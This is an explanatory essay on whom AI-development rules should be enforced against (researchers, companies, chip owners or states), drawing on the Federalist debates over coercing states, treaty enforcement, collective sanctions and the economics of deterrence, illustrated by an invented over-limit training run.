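# Whom to enforce against in governing dangerous AI: individuals, companies, chip owners or states

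## What does it mean to enforce a rule on a person, a company or a state?

Governments have begun to pass laws on the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers have proposed stricter ones, including treaties. Any such rule needs someone to obey it and someone to answer for a breach. These could be the researchers and executives who do the work, the companies that employ them, the firms that own or rent out the chips, or the states where all this happens. Americans faced a similar choice when they debated their constitution in 1787 and 1788. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison argued that courts can enforce law on individuals, but only force can make a disobedient state comply. Sanctions officials, nuclear inspectors and international judges have since faced similar choices, and their experience is relevant to AI.

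### A training run in two countries

Suppose a company based in country A wants to build a more capable AI model than its rivals have. It rents chips in a data centre in country B from the cloud company that owns them, and trains the model over 100 days using 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Both countries forbid training with more than 10²⁶ operations, as a treaty they have signed requires. The company's chief executive approved the run, and forty engineers carried it out.

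Several people and organisations could have stopped it. The chief executive could have withheld approval. The engineers could have refused, though one refusal among forty would probably have changed little. The cloud company could have cut off access to the chips. A's regulator could have ordered the company to halt, and B's police could have switched off the power at the data centre.

The list of those who could be penalized is different. A court in A could fine the company or imprison its chief executive. A court in B could fine the cloud company, which has buildings and bank accounts there, but it could not imprison the chief executive unless A handed them over or they travelled to B. If A's government knew about the run and ignored it, A's courts would probably do little. B and other states would then have to decide whether to act against A itself, for instance by restricting trade, which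 would hurt many people with no connection to the company.

### Who has the duty, who bears the penalty and who imposes it

Three terms help keep these questions apart. The *duty-bearer* is the person or body that must follow the rule. The *sanction-bearer* is the person or body penalized when someone breaks the rule. The *enforcer* is whoever imposes the penalty or steps in to stop the breach.

In ordinary criminal law, the person bound by a rule is usually the person punished when it is broken. *General Theory of Law and State* (Kelsen, 1961) describes law as a coercive order. If a man commits murder, someone designated by the legal order uses coercion against him. But Kelsen thought the earliest organised sanction was blood revenge, in which the victim's relatives retaliated against the murderer and his group, so a cousin who had killed nobody could also be punished.

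International law routinely separates the roles. Under Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state must pass penal laws that prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the state to do. The penalties may be criminal or administrative, according to a note from the OPCW, which oversees the convention. So a chemist who makes nerve gas breaks a national law, and a national court can send the chemist to prison. If the state never passed such a law, the state has breached the convention.

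Vázquez (2005), in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, found that, with few exceptions, international rules about companies oblige states to regulate companies rather than binding the companies directly. The treaty against bribing foreign officials, for example, obliges states to make bribery a crime. A company that pays a bribe does not violate the treaty, because only states can violate it, and only they answer for violations internationally. In this arrangement, which can be called *relay enforcement*, a treaty binds states, and the states punish persons and companies under their own law. An AI treaty could involve several such steps. It might oblige state A to license large training runs. A would then grant the company a licence with conditions, and if the company broke them, a court could jail the manager responsible, even if the treaty did not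 mention managers.

A state can also become responsible for private acts by endorsing them. After militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Iranian authorities endorsed the seizure. As Vázquez recounts, the International Court of Justice held that this endorsement made Iran internationally responsible for conduct that would otherwise have been private.

The available penalties depend on whom the rule is enforced against. Fleming (2020) explains in *Leviathan on Trial* that under current international law only individuals face criminal punishment, while a state that commits a wrongful act owes reparations. A court's jurisdiction also limits whom it can try. At Nuremberg, prosecutors tried the managers of companies implicated in Nazi atrocities but not the companies themselves, because, according to Vázquez, the tribunal had jurisdiction only over human beings.

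### "Individual" and "collective" are relative terms

The government of A sees the company in the invented case as a single legal person that it can fine, while the people who work there see it as a group of people. Forty of them ran the training, but hundreds of others could lose their jobs because of a large fine, and the shareholders would lose money too. Country A is likewise both one party to the treaty and several million people. Fleming notes that supporters and critics of punishing states both worry about harming innocent individuals, and the worry applies to companies on a smaller scale.

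The clearest way to classify enforcement is by whether it falls on human beings or on groups. *Individual-level enforcement* means penalties or restraints on natural persons, such as fines, prison, the loss of a licence or a travel ban. *Collective-level enforcement* means penalties or restraints on a company, a state or another group as a whole. A fine on the company is therefore collective, even though A's law treats the company as a person.

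However, corporate law regulates the internal structure of companies, and no international equivalent does this for states. Fleming argues that many states therefore lack the organisation that a responsible agent needs. State A's regulator can rely on a company having directors whose decisions count as the company's, because A's law requires it. State B can't assume that A is organised this way, since A's ministries may be pursuing different policies.

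One reason to penalise groups, even though the innocent suffer too, is that a group can decide something that none of its members wanted. Fleming borrows an example from the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen. A committee of three admits doctoral students who excel in writing, numeracy, creativity and motivation, and it settles each criterion by majority vote. One member thinks an applicant is weak in numeracy and motivation, another thinks she is weak in writing, and the third thinks she is weak in creativity. Each criterion passes by two votes to one, so the committee admits her, although every member, deciding alone, would have turned her down. A company that voted on four safety checks in this way could approve a dangerous training run, and a prosecutor would find no one who had intended it. Intent is easier to place in the invented case, because the chief executive approved the run.

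### Four targets, and why chips matter

Researchers and executives have the know-how and make the decisions. They design and start training runs, and they can refuse to do so. Developers, the companies that train AI models, control the money, the staff and the finished model. *Compute holders*, which own, sell or rent out the specialised chips, control access to the machines. States control their territory, including the police, the courts and the border.

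Chip owners belong on this list because developers use chips to train AI models. In a *training run*, computers process a very large body of data and repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model until its output improves. One arithmetic operation by a computer is a *FLOP*, and the total number of these operations measures the size of the run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats that total as a proxy for what the model may be able to do. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips.) *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them would prohibit training above a set total, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in the invented case falls within that range.

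Some arithmetic shows what such a number means in practice. The research institute Epoch AI converts FLOP into chip time by dividing the total by the speed that the chips actually reach, and uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for one chip. Assume that the chips in country B reach 40 per cent of that peak. The number that the company must rent for 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, is then:

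2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 58,500 chips

A single chip would need about 16,000 years to complete the run. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip per hour, the run would cost around $280 million. The company could rent fewer chips for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Even a nine-month run would take nearly 22,000 chips.

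Real training runs are about this large. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known AI data centre has about as much computing power as 700,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A chart by Poleg in *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay for that. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can train at the frontier, and only once or twice a year.

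Developers also do not necessarily own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the split between developer and chip owner in the invented case is ordinary. Ownership is also concentrated, with five companies holding around 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

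All of this could change. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a limit set at today's frontier would be a twenty-fifth of the frontier in two years if the trend held. Algorithms are also becoming more efficient, and developers are shifting computing power from training models to running them, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes. If a few hundred chips are ever enough for a dangerous model, enforcing rules against chip owners will achieve little, and enforcers will have to target individuals, developers and states instead.

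### Stopping a run and punishing it

The political theorist Toni Erskine, in a summary from the Carnegie Council, defines punishment as the deliberate infliction of a burden on an offender in response to an offence. Kelsen regarded the threat of punishment, which comes before the act, as the characteristic technique of law. But a threat prevents an act only if the person threatened takes it seriously and has more to lose than to gain.

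Suppose a forbidden training run would earn a company $10 billion, and the company expects an even chance of conviction. It would expect to lose money on the run only if the fine were more than $20 billion, which a company worth $15 billion cannot pay. Prison for the chief executive doesn't depend on what the company can pay, but it may still fail to deter one who sincerely believes that the model is safe, or that a rival will build it anyway.

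Society can tolerate some failures to deter most offences because courts can compensate the victims and punish the offender. This reasoning fails if the harm can't be repaired. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider human extinction a likely result of the current course of AI development. They want governments to build an "Off Switch" in advance, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier development on demand. If they are right about the stakes, there may be no courts left to punish anyone afterwards. Even in a less extreme case, punishing a developer won't recover the copies that criminals have made of its dangerous model.

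Enforcement depends heavily on timing. In the invented case, the run passes the legal limit on day 50. If B's regulator hears of it on day 30, it can have the chips shut off before anyone has exceeded the limit. By day 101, the model exists as a set of files that the company can send anywhere. Regulators can act early because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, training compute can be estimated before the model exists, but they have to know about the run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that developers notify the government beforehand. A developer that wants to hide a run will not do this, so the warning may have to come from the chip owner or one of the forty engineers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among its methods for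 detecting violations.

The law can also punish a risky act that has not yet caused harm. Courts convict drunk drivers who have hit nobody, and in some jurisdictions, as Fleming mentions, they do so without proof of intent. A penalty for exceeding a FLOP limit works the same way, because the offence is the training run itself. This helps only if the authorities can also secure the model.

A rule that stops training runs in advance if they exceed a fixed compute limit will block some harmless runs and miss some dangerous smaller ones. Training compute predicts risk poorly, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, partly because it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. Someone who expects the worst accidents to be serious but repairable can reasonably prefer that regulators wait for evidence of harm and then punish it, but someone who shares Barnett and Scher's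 fears will think regulators must not wait.

An order to stop and a penalty may also have to go to different people. The order is useful only if it goes to someone who can halt the run within hours, whereas a court can penalize anyone whose liberty or property it can reach. On day 30, B's regulator would do best to call the cloud company, but any trial of the chief executive will take place in A.

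## Why did Hamilton and Madison think states could not be coerced by law?

### Congress asked and the states decided

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, came into force in March 1781. They let Congress make war, sign treaties and borrow money, but not tax anyone. When Congress needed money or soldiers, it issued a *requisition*, setting a quota for each of the thirteen states. Ruppert (2015) explains in *Coercive Powers Amendment* that Article VIII left the state legislatures to levy the taxes, and Article XIII required every state to abide by Congress's decisions. Neither article contained a penalty, so the states had a duty to comply but no one faced a sanction if they didn't.

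According to a Board of Treasury circular of 1786, Congress had requisitioned $11,977,062 from the states since September 1782, and by 30 June 1786 they had paid about $3.45 million, or 29 per cent. About a fifth of that payment came in certificates for unpaid interest rather than in coin. The requisitioned total appears to include $3,777,062 that Congress requested only in August 1786, after the count of payments ended. Without that request, the states had paid about 42 per cent of what Congress had asked for.

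The states paid a smaller share of Congress's requisitions over time. They paid roughly half in 1781 and 1782, according to an article in Financial History (2017), but only 2 per cent of the August 1786 requisition, according to another in the same magazine (2015). Poverty doesn't fully explain the decline. Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, found that the states were more able to raise money after the war but less willing to hand it over. Cain and Dougherty (1999), in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, a study of the 1786 uprising of indebted Massachusetts farmers, concluded that the states had enough resources to fund a national army.

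A state could lose by paying Congress even when the union as a whole gained. Suppose that every dollar paid to Congress bought three dollars' worth of defence, spread evenly over the thirteen states. The state that paid would get back only 23 cents on the dollar. On these numbers no state should have paid anything, yet the states paid millions. Dougherty (2001), in *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, calls this a fundamental mystery of the period. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) offers a partial answer from data on troop requisitions. With one caveat, the data better fit the claim that states contributed when the army protected their own interests than the claim that they contributed out of duty to the union. That would help explain why payments fell off after the peace.

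### Why a law needs a penalty

In the autumn of 1787 the states had to decide whether to replace the Articles of Confederation with a constitution drafted in Philadelphia that summer. Hamilton, Madison and John Jay defended the new constitution in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays addressed to the people of New York. In *No. 15. The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union*, Hamilton argued that the Confederation's main fault was that Congress made laws for states as collective bodies and not for the people who lived in them. Congress's resolutions were legally binding in theory, but the states treated them as recommendations.

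Hamilton argued that a law needs a penalty for disobedience, because without one it is only advice. A government can inflict a penalty through courts or through military force, and he thought that courts could inflict it only on human beings. He called this evident and gave little argument for it, but an example shows why. When a merchant ignores a judgment, the court sends a sheriff, and one merchant can't fight off the sheriff and everyone the sheriff can call on. Virginia had sheriffs and a militia of its own, so a judge who ruled against Virginia would have needed an army to carry out the ruling. Hamilton concluded that in a union whose laws bind only states, every breach involves a state of war.

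Hamilton thought independent nations could sensibly form a league for purposes spelled out in advance, provided they understood that it rested on good faith. But he expected little from good faith. Early in the eighteenth century, European powers had formed triple and quadruple alliances to keep the peace, and had broken them almost at once. In the Quill Project's record of the Philadelphia debates, Madison explains that if one party breaks any article of a treaty, the law of nations allows the others to treat the whole treaty as dissolved, unless they prefer to compel the offender to repair the breach.

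Hamilton also explained why states would default. The members of a legislature share the blame for a bad act, so each feels less shame than a person who acted alone. People in power dislike outside control. And state legislators who have to carry out a federal measure will first consider whether it suits their state, usually without knowing the national reasons for it. Under the Confederation, thirteen legislatures did this for every important measure.

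### Why force against a state means war

Madison had once favoured force. In March 1781 he and two colleagues proposed an *Amendment to Give Congress Coercive Power over the States and Their Citizens*. It would have let Congress use the army and navy against a defaulting state, seize the ships and goods of the state or any of its citizens, and cut off its trade until it complied. According to Ruppert, Madison told Thomas Jefferson that two or three armed vessels would be enough to make most states comply. New York's assembly had gone further the previous October, proposing that the commander-in-chief march troops into any state that fell short of its quota. A committee with one member from each state weakened Madison's draft, and the amendment never passed.

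By 1787 Madison had doubts about coercing states. In a letter to George Washington that April, he still wanted the new constitution to declare a right of coercion, but he hoped the government would never need it, given the "difficulty & awkwardness" of using force on a state's collective will. On 30 May George Mason argued, according to the Convention's records, that states could not be punished collectively. The next day the delegates considered a clause that authorised force against a delinquent state. According to his own notes, in the Project Gutenberg edition, Madison told them he had come to doubt that force could be practicable, just or effective when used against a whole people rather than individuals. He argued that an attack on a state would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment, and that the state would probably treat it as the end of every agreement that bound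 it. The delegates postponed the clause without dissent.

In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton described what would happen if the union used force against a state that failed to meet its quota. The union would need a large standing army. It could not afford one, and if it could, the army would turn it into a military despotism. More than one state would usually be in default, and they would have good reason to defend one another. A large state could win over neighbours that had met their own quotas by persuading them that their common liberty was in danger. Foreign powers would be glad to help. The stronger coalition would probably win, whether or not it had the law on its side, and Hamilton expected the first war of this kind to end the union.

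The Dutch Republic was an apparent counterexample, having survived for two centuries on contributions from its provinces. *The Federalist 20*, which Madison wrote with Hamilton's help, explains how the republic collected them. When some provinces did not pay, the others advanced the money and tried to recover it afterwards. Holland was rich and powerful enough to do this, and more than once the union collected arrears by military force. Madison called that "practicable, though dreadful" in a confederacy where one member is stronger than all the rest and several are too small to resist. He thought it "utterly impracticable" where several members are equally strong and each could defend itself for a long time, as the larger American states could.

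Ellsworth's evidence also suggests that collective coercion sometimes works. Ellsworth, one of Connecticut's delegates in Philadelphia, argued at his state's ratifying convention on 4 January 1788 that confederacies need some means of coercion. His example was the Amphictyonic council, a league of Greek states, which fined the Boeotians for breaking one of its decrees. When they refused to pay, the council confiscated their whole territory, and they were then glad to settle.

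In August 1787, Jefferson wrote to Edward Carrington that a single frigate could soon collect what any state owed by levying it on the state's commerce. Stopping cargoes outside a harbour takes much less force than an invasion, and the ship can leave when the state pays. Hamilton's two essays discuss armies but not blockades. He therefore presents a choice between courts and war that leaves out economic pressure, which Madison had proposed in 1781.

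Ellsworth added an argument from fairness on 7 January. He said everyone agreed that the union needed some means of coercion, and that it had to choose between law and arms. An army sent against a delinquent state would harm the innocent and the guilty alike, whereas a court picks out the guilty person. This objection applies even to coercion that works, including Jefferson's frigate, since merchants who had paid their taxes would lose their cargoes too. Modern theorists of group punishment reply that the innocent members can sometimes restrain the guilty ones.

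### How default hides and spreads

Even a union with a strong army would often not know when to use it. Most defaults would concern money, and a state that did not pay could always claim it was unable to. Hamilton thought Congress could seldom disprove this with enough certainty to justify force. The majority faction in Congress would also be tempted to excuse its friends and punish its opponents. An AI treaty would raise the same problem if country B, in the invented case, failed to inspect its data centres and blamed a shortage of trained inspectors.

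A state could also appear to comply. In 1782 Congress stopped paying interest to its domestic creditors, and Pennsylvania began giving those who lived there state certificates instead. According to Financial History, Pennsylvania then accepted the certificates as tax payments and credited them towards its requisition. On paper, this met part of the requisition and relieved Congress of a debt, but Congress never received the coin it needed to pay its other creditors and its running costs.

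Once some states defaulted, others copied them. Hamilton thought the states that paid would usually find it easier to stop paying too than to go to war with those that did not, until "the guilt of all would thus become the security of all". He called war the violent death of a confederacy and this imitation its more natural death. Ellsworth had seen something similar in Connecticut. Late in the Revolutionary War, his state and one or two others were paying 80 or 100 dollars a man to recruit soldiers, while some states' regiments had hardly enough men to wait on their officers. After the war, some states paid nothing, and others that had paid at first became "equally remiss" when they saw they were carrying the whole burden. Dougherty's *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* quotes Edmund Randolph of Virginia's complaint that every state used the probable default of the others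 as its pretext for not paying.

This differs from the purely selfish calculation above, in which a state that gets back 23 cents on the dollar withholds its money whatever the others do. A state that copies defaulters would have paid if the others had, so proof that everyone else is paying might keep it paying without any penalty. Hamilton didn't pursue this possibility. He might have been sceptical because, as the word *pretext* in Randolph's complaint suggests, a state that wants an excuse will probably find another one.

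### The remedy and Hamilton's own objection to it

Hamilton wanted the union to make laws for individual citizens and enforce them through its own courts, without waiting for state legislatures to act. Johnson similarly told the Connecticut convention that the new government would still use force, but it would be the force of law, applied by magistrates only to individuals who failed in their duty.

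In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton anticipated the objection that a state could obstruct a federal law it disliked, and the union would then be back to using force. He answered by distinguishing failure to act from resistance. If a federal tax needs a state law to take effect, the legislature can defeat the tax by doing nothing, or by passing a law that achieves nothing, and few voters will notice. If federal officers collect the tax directly from merchants, the state can stop it only by forbidding the collection or arresting the collectors, which everyone can see.

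Open resistance is also risky for the people who lead it. State judges would declare the legislature's acts void unless they joined the conspiracy. The public would have to side with its legislature against a federal government acting within the law. Hamilton therefore expected such attempts to be rare, except where the federal government had become tyrannical.

Hamilton did not think courts could deal with every conflict. Magistrates could handle disorderly individuals, and the union would have more resources than any single state for putting down a local insurrection. But some feuds spread through a whole nation or a very large part of it. These commonly end in revolution or the break-up of the country, and Hamilton conceded that no form of government can always avoid or control them. Ellsworth made much the same point on 7 January, saying that no constitution can stop the states and the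 union from fighting if they want to.

### Five premises

The federalist argument can be set out as five premises.

1. Groups such as states yield only to force.
2. Groups can easily disguise a default, as inability or as compliance.
3. Default spreads, because members that comply copy those that don't.
4. Courts can compel individuals.
5. A court system exists that can reach the individuals concerned, and people accept it as legitimate.

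If all five premises are true, a union should address its laws to individuals and leave state governments out of enforcement. If the last premise is false, the union has no good option, because states will still default and nobody can try individuals instead. Americans in 1787 could take the last premise almost for granted, because they already had courts and juries in every state and were about to vote on the new federal courts through elected conventions. World federalists, who want to extend the argument to all countries, would first have to create such courts.

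### What happened in the United States

The new government soon had to enforce an unpopular tax against individuals. In 1791 Congress taxed distilled spirits, and farmers in western Pennsylvania who made whiskey from their grain refused to pay and attacked the collectors. In July 1794 several hundred armed men burned down the house of John Neville, the regional tax inspector. A Supreme Court justice certified that the courts could no longer enforce the law there, and President Washington called out nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states. The resistance collapsed without a battle. Courts convicted two men of treason, and Washington pardoned both.

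The Whiskey Rebellion mostly fits Hamilton's prediction. No state joined the rebels, so the government could treat them as individual lawbreakers. But the courts could operate only after an army had restored order, and the whiskey tax remained hard to collect until Congress repealed it in 1802. Courts can compel individuals if there are only a few of them or if a government is willing to send troops.

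South Carolina tried open resistance in 1832. A state convention declared two federal tariffs void and forbade anyone to collect them in the state from February 1833. As Hamilton had foreseen, the state could not defeat the tariffs by doing nothing, because importers paid them to federal customs officers. President Andrew Jackson threatened to use force, and Congress passed a law that allowed him to do so and to move the customs houses to forts or ships, out of reach of state officials. No other state joined South Carolina. But Congress also agreed to lower the tariffs, and the convention then withdrew its ordinance, so it is hard to tell how much the threat achieved. *The Riddle of Federalism and the Genesis of Interposition* traces state legislatures' practice of monitoring and challenging federal acts back to Hamilton's and Madison's own essays, which suggests that the Federalists did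 not simply oppose such challenges.

Secession was the kind of conflict that Hamilton had conceded no government could always control. In December 1860, President James Buchanan denied that Congress had the power to force a state to stay in the union, and he quoted Madison's speech of 31 May 1787 in support. Buchanan also reported that the federal judge, attorney and marshal in South Carolina had resigned. That left nobody there to enforce federal law on individuals, so premise 5 had failed. Eleven states eventually seceded. When Abraham Lincoln called up troops in April 1861, he described their opponents as "combinations" too powerful for the courts, as if they were a large group of lawbreakers, but the war that followed was fought between armies and killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The government later charged the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, with treason but never tried him.

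The Supreme Court later turned the framers' preference for laws on individuals into a constitutional rule. In *New York v. United States* (1992), it struck down a requirement that each state either regulate the disposal of its low-level radioactive waste as Congress directed or take ownership of the waste. The Court held that Congress may regulate individuals but may not order a state to regulate them, which lawyers call the *anti-commandeering* rule. It reasoned in part that voters will blame the wrong officials if Congress can make a state carry out federal policies. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court applied the same rule to strike down a law that made local police chiefs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers.

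The anti-commandeering rule limits what Congress may do, so it is not evidence that states would have disobeyed. But it does show how far relay enforcement departs from the federalist model. A treaty that requires country A to license large training runs gives A's government the kind of order that Congress may not give New York.

Congress can still influence states through money. In 1984 it passed a law to withhold part of the federal highway funds from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), and by 1988 every state had complied. The penalty fell on each state as a whole and worked without an army, so Premise 1 is too strong. Groups can yield when an enforcer is able to withhold something they want. The Congress of the 1780s had almost nothing to withhold, because its money came from the states.

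### The danger of power over individuals

The Constitution's opponents, the Antifederalists, thought that the Federalists had exaggerated the problem. *Federal Farmer 17*, an essay by a pseudonymous Antifederalist, estimates that Congress had asked for about $36 million over about ten years and the states had paid about $24 million. Much of the rest was unpaid because the value of paper money changed suddenly. These figures include the war years, when the states paid more, so they can be roughly right even though the Board of Treasury found that the states paid a much smaller share of what Congress asked for after 1782.

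The Federal Farmer was mainly concerned with liberty. He thought direct federal taxes would bring into the states thousands of officers who depended only on the union. Under requisitions, the state governments stood between Congress and the citizen, and the state legislatures represented the people far more fully than the new Congress would. He accepted that coercing a state was dangerous, but thought the defects of the Confederation were trivial compared with the loss of free government.

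Luther Martin, who had been a Maryland delegate in Philadelphia, described what individuals might suffer. In *Genuine Information X*, he warned that a citizen with a claim against someone from another state would have to use the federal courts, and could face an appeal to the supreme court even from the remotest part of the country. In *Genuine Information VIII*, he predicted that the federal government would call a state's opposition rebellion, suspend habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) and jail dissenters far from home. According to a passage in the Maryland State Archives, he also thought it unjust that citizens who took up arms on their state's orders could hang for treason. An engineer whose government orders a training run that an international court treats as a crime would be in a similar position.

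Madison replied in *The Federalist 46*, which EDSITEment excerpts, that the state governments would protect citizens against a federal army. Maryland's failed to do so in September 1861, after Lincoln had suspended habeas corpus. Soldiers arrested members of its legislature whom the federal government suspected of favouring secession, and held some of them in forts in New York and Boston. Martin's prediction came true in his own state, though in a war that the federal government had strong reasons to fight.

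The Federal Farmer would have let Congress collect import duties directly and requisition anything more from the states. If a state failed to pay its quota within a set time, Congress could collect the money from the state's citizens, with interest. State legislatures that represented a majority of the people could block a requisition they thought improper. Congress would then rarely need its power over individuals, and would never have to send an army against a state merely because its legislature had failed to act. But Congress would need collectors, and records of who owned what, in a state whose officials had just refused to help.

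## When does punishing a group work better than punishing its members?

### Making a group police its own members

Ellsworth objected that an army sent against a state would hurt the innocent along with the guilty. The law professor Daryl Levinson, in *Collective Sanctions* (2003), gave a practical reason for penalising the innocent anyway. An authority may punish a group's members without blaming them, "simply because they are in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control" the wrongdoers. Liptak, in *Is the group responsible for the individual's crime?*, gives the example of a grandmother evicted from public housing because her grandson sold drugs from their apartment. She lives with him and may already know about the dealing, while the police would have to catch him at it.

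Punishing a group works only if someone in it knows about the offence or can easily find out, and has some power over the offender. The members must also dislike the penalty more than they dislike confronting the offender. Dillbary and Miceli (2023) explain in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* that borrowers from the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh usually meet these conditions. The bank can't tell which villagers will repay, so it lends to small groups whose members guarantee one another's loans. The villagers know each other's businesses, and they choose their own partners, so they can leave out anyone they distrust.

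Punishing a group works less well when the group is large, because members tend to leave the policing to each other. Members may also have no power over the offender, as when a dictator breaks a treaty and other countries penalise his subjects. Loyalty can also lead members to defend the offender. Hamilton expected the states to defend one another against the union's army, and the economist Friedel Bolle concluded in 2021 that collective punishment may work against criminals but never against freedom fighters. Engineers who believed that a forbidden training run protected their country might defend one another too.

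Authorities also punish groups for reasons unrelated to policing. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* finds that delegated policing explains only a small subset of the punishments that Athenians imposed on groups.

Companies are better placed than most groups to police their members because they assign the work, set the pay and can dismiss people. An AI company's managers can hardly overlook a run on 58,500 rented chips, but they may have ordered it themselves.

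### How large a penalty has to be

In the standard economic model of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in 1968, a person commits an offence if the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities catch and convict the offender, *s* the size of the penalty and *b* the offender's gain. The penalty deters if

p × s ≥ b

In a hypothetical case, a forbidden training run would earn a company $5 billion, the executive who approves it $100 million and an engineer who works on it $1 million. The table shows the smallest penalty that would deter each of them at two chances of conviction.

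| Offender | Gain | Penalty needed at p = 0.25 | Penalty needed at p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $5 billion | $20 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Executive | $100 million | $400 million | $133 million |
| Engineer | $1 million | $4 million | $1.3 million |

Suppose the executive owns $150 million. At p = 0.25, the court needs to collect $400 million, but it could collect only $250 million even if it took everything the executive owns and the $100 million gain. The executive is rich but still *judgment-proof*, the legal term for someone who has too little money to pay what a court orders. To make up the difference, a prison sentence would have to be at least as unwelcome to the executive as losing another $150 million.

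If the company's monitoring and reporting of its staff raised the engineer's chance of conviction to 0.75, the penalty needed to deter the engineer would fall from $4 million to about $1.3 million. The same increase would lower the executive's penalty to an amount the executive could pay as a fine, but the executive probably controls the monitoring. Company monitoring therefore works better against a disobedient engineer than against a chief executive, unless the board or a whistleblower can act independently.

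People don't always calculate like this. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, cite evidence that a likely small penalty deters people more than an unlikely large one with the same expected value. This is another reason to raise *p*. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Battle for our Souls*, add that the law can deter by expressing society's condemnation, and that people make most decisions by intuition. An engineer may refuse a run simply because it is illegal.

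### What a company can do to its employees

A fine on a company deters its employees only if the company can pass enough of the threat on to them. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example in which it can't. Taking care lowers an employee's chance of causing a $500,000 accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent, which reduces the expected harm by $15,000. It costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000, so it is worthwhile.

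The company is liable for the whole $500,000 and wants its employees to be careful. But it can't observe how careful they are, and the most it can do after an accident is withhold their pay. To attract a careful employee, it has to offer $32,323, payable only if no accident happens. That leaves a careful employee with an expected $30,000 after the cost of taking care. A careless employee on the same contract can expect $31,030, so employees are better off financially if they are careless.

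If the state also fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, the company must raise the pay to $33,333 to make up for the risk. A careful employee still expects $30,000, but a careless one now expects only $28,000. The company's expected cost per employee also falls, from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would then reduce the company's liability to $400,000, so that the two penalties together equal the harm.

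The state can collect more from an employee than an employer can because it can jail people who don't pay, which gives them a reason to borrow from friends and relatives. It can also use prison as a penalty in its own right. Polinsky and Shavell would reserve prison for employees who fall below a set standard of care. In theory, everyone would meet the standard and nobody would go to prison. But employees who feared a mistaken conviction might become too cautious or avoid useful work.

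In this model, raising the company's fine above the harm does not make its employees more careful, because the company is already doing all it can. The exception is when the company may escape detection. Its fine should then equal the harm divided by the chance of being held liable, so a $500,000 accident with a one-in-four chance of liability calls for a $2 million fine. This formula suits activities that are worth allowing if their benefits exceed their harms. A rule meant to stop every forbidden run needs a penalty based on the offender's gain, as in the table.

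Companies can also weaken the state's penalties. Many reimburse their managers for fines and legal costs, though they can't serve a prison sentence for them. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement against both the company and the managers.

### Making a company report itself

In American law a company is generally liable for offences that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it had told them not to. This gives the company a reason to prevent offences, but not always a reason to look for them. Suppose the company in the invented case faces a $20 billion fine whenever one of its engineers starts a forbidden run without permission. Without monitoring, the chance of conviction is 0.25, so each breach costs the company an expected $5 billion. If it monitors its staff and reports what it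 finds, the chance rises to 0.75 and the expected cost to $15 billion. Monitoring would therefore save the company money only if it prevented more than two-thirds of breaches.

Arlen and Kraakman call this kind of problem a perverse effect of strict liability. They recommend high penalties, reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that does all three should still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection, because otherwise it would not bear the full cost of its risky activities. Suppose each breach does $3 billion of harm, and the chance of detection is 75% with monitoring and 25% without it. A company that monitors would pay $4 billion for a detected breach, and one that doesn't would pay $20 billion. The expected penalty for a breach is then $3 billion with monitoring and $5 billion without it.

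With the discount, however, directors who want the forbidden run could earn the $5 billion, report the company, pay $4 billion and keep the difference. Admati and colleagues find that discounts for self-reporting and compliance programmes can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. A legislature could limit the discount to offences in which senior management took no part, but prosecutors would then have to find out what senior management knew.

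Very harsh penalties can also discourage monitoring, as the law professors Hamdani and Klement show for professional firms such as accounting partnerships. An accountant who thinks that reporting a colleague might destroy the firm has a strong reason not to look for misconduct. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in the Enron case. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm.

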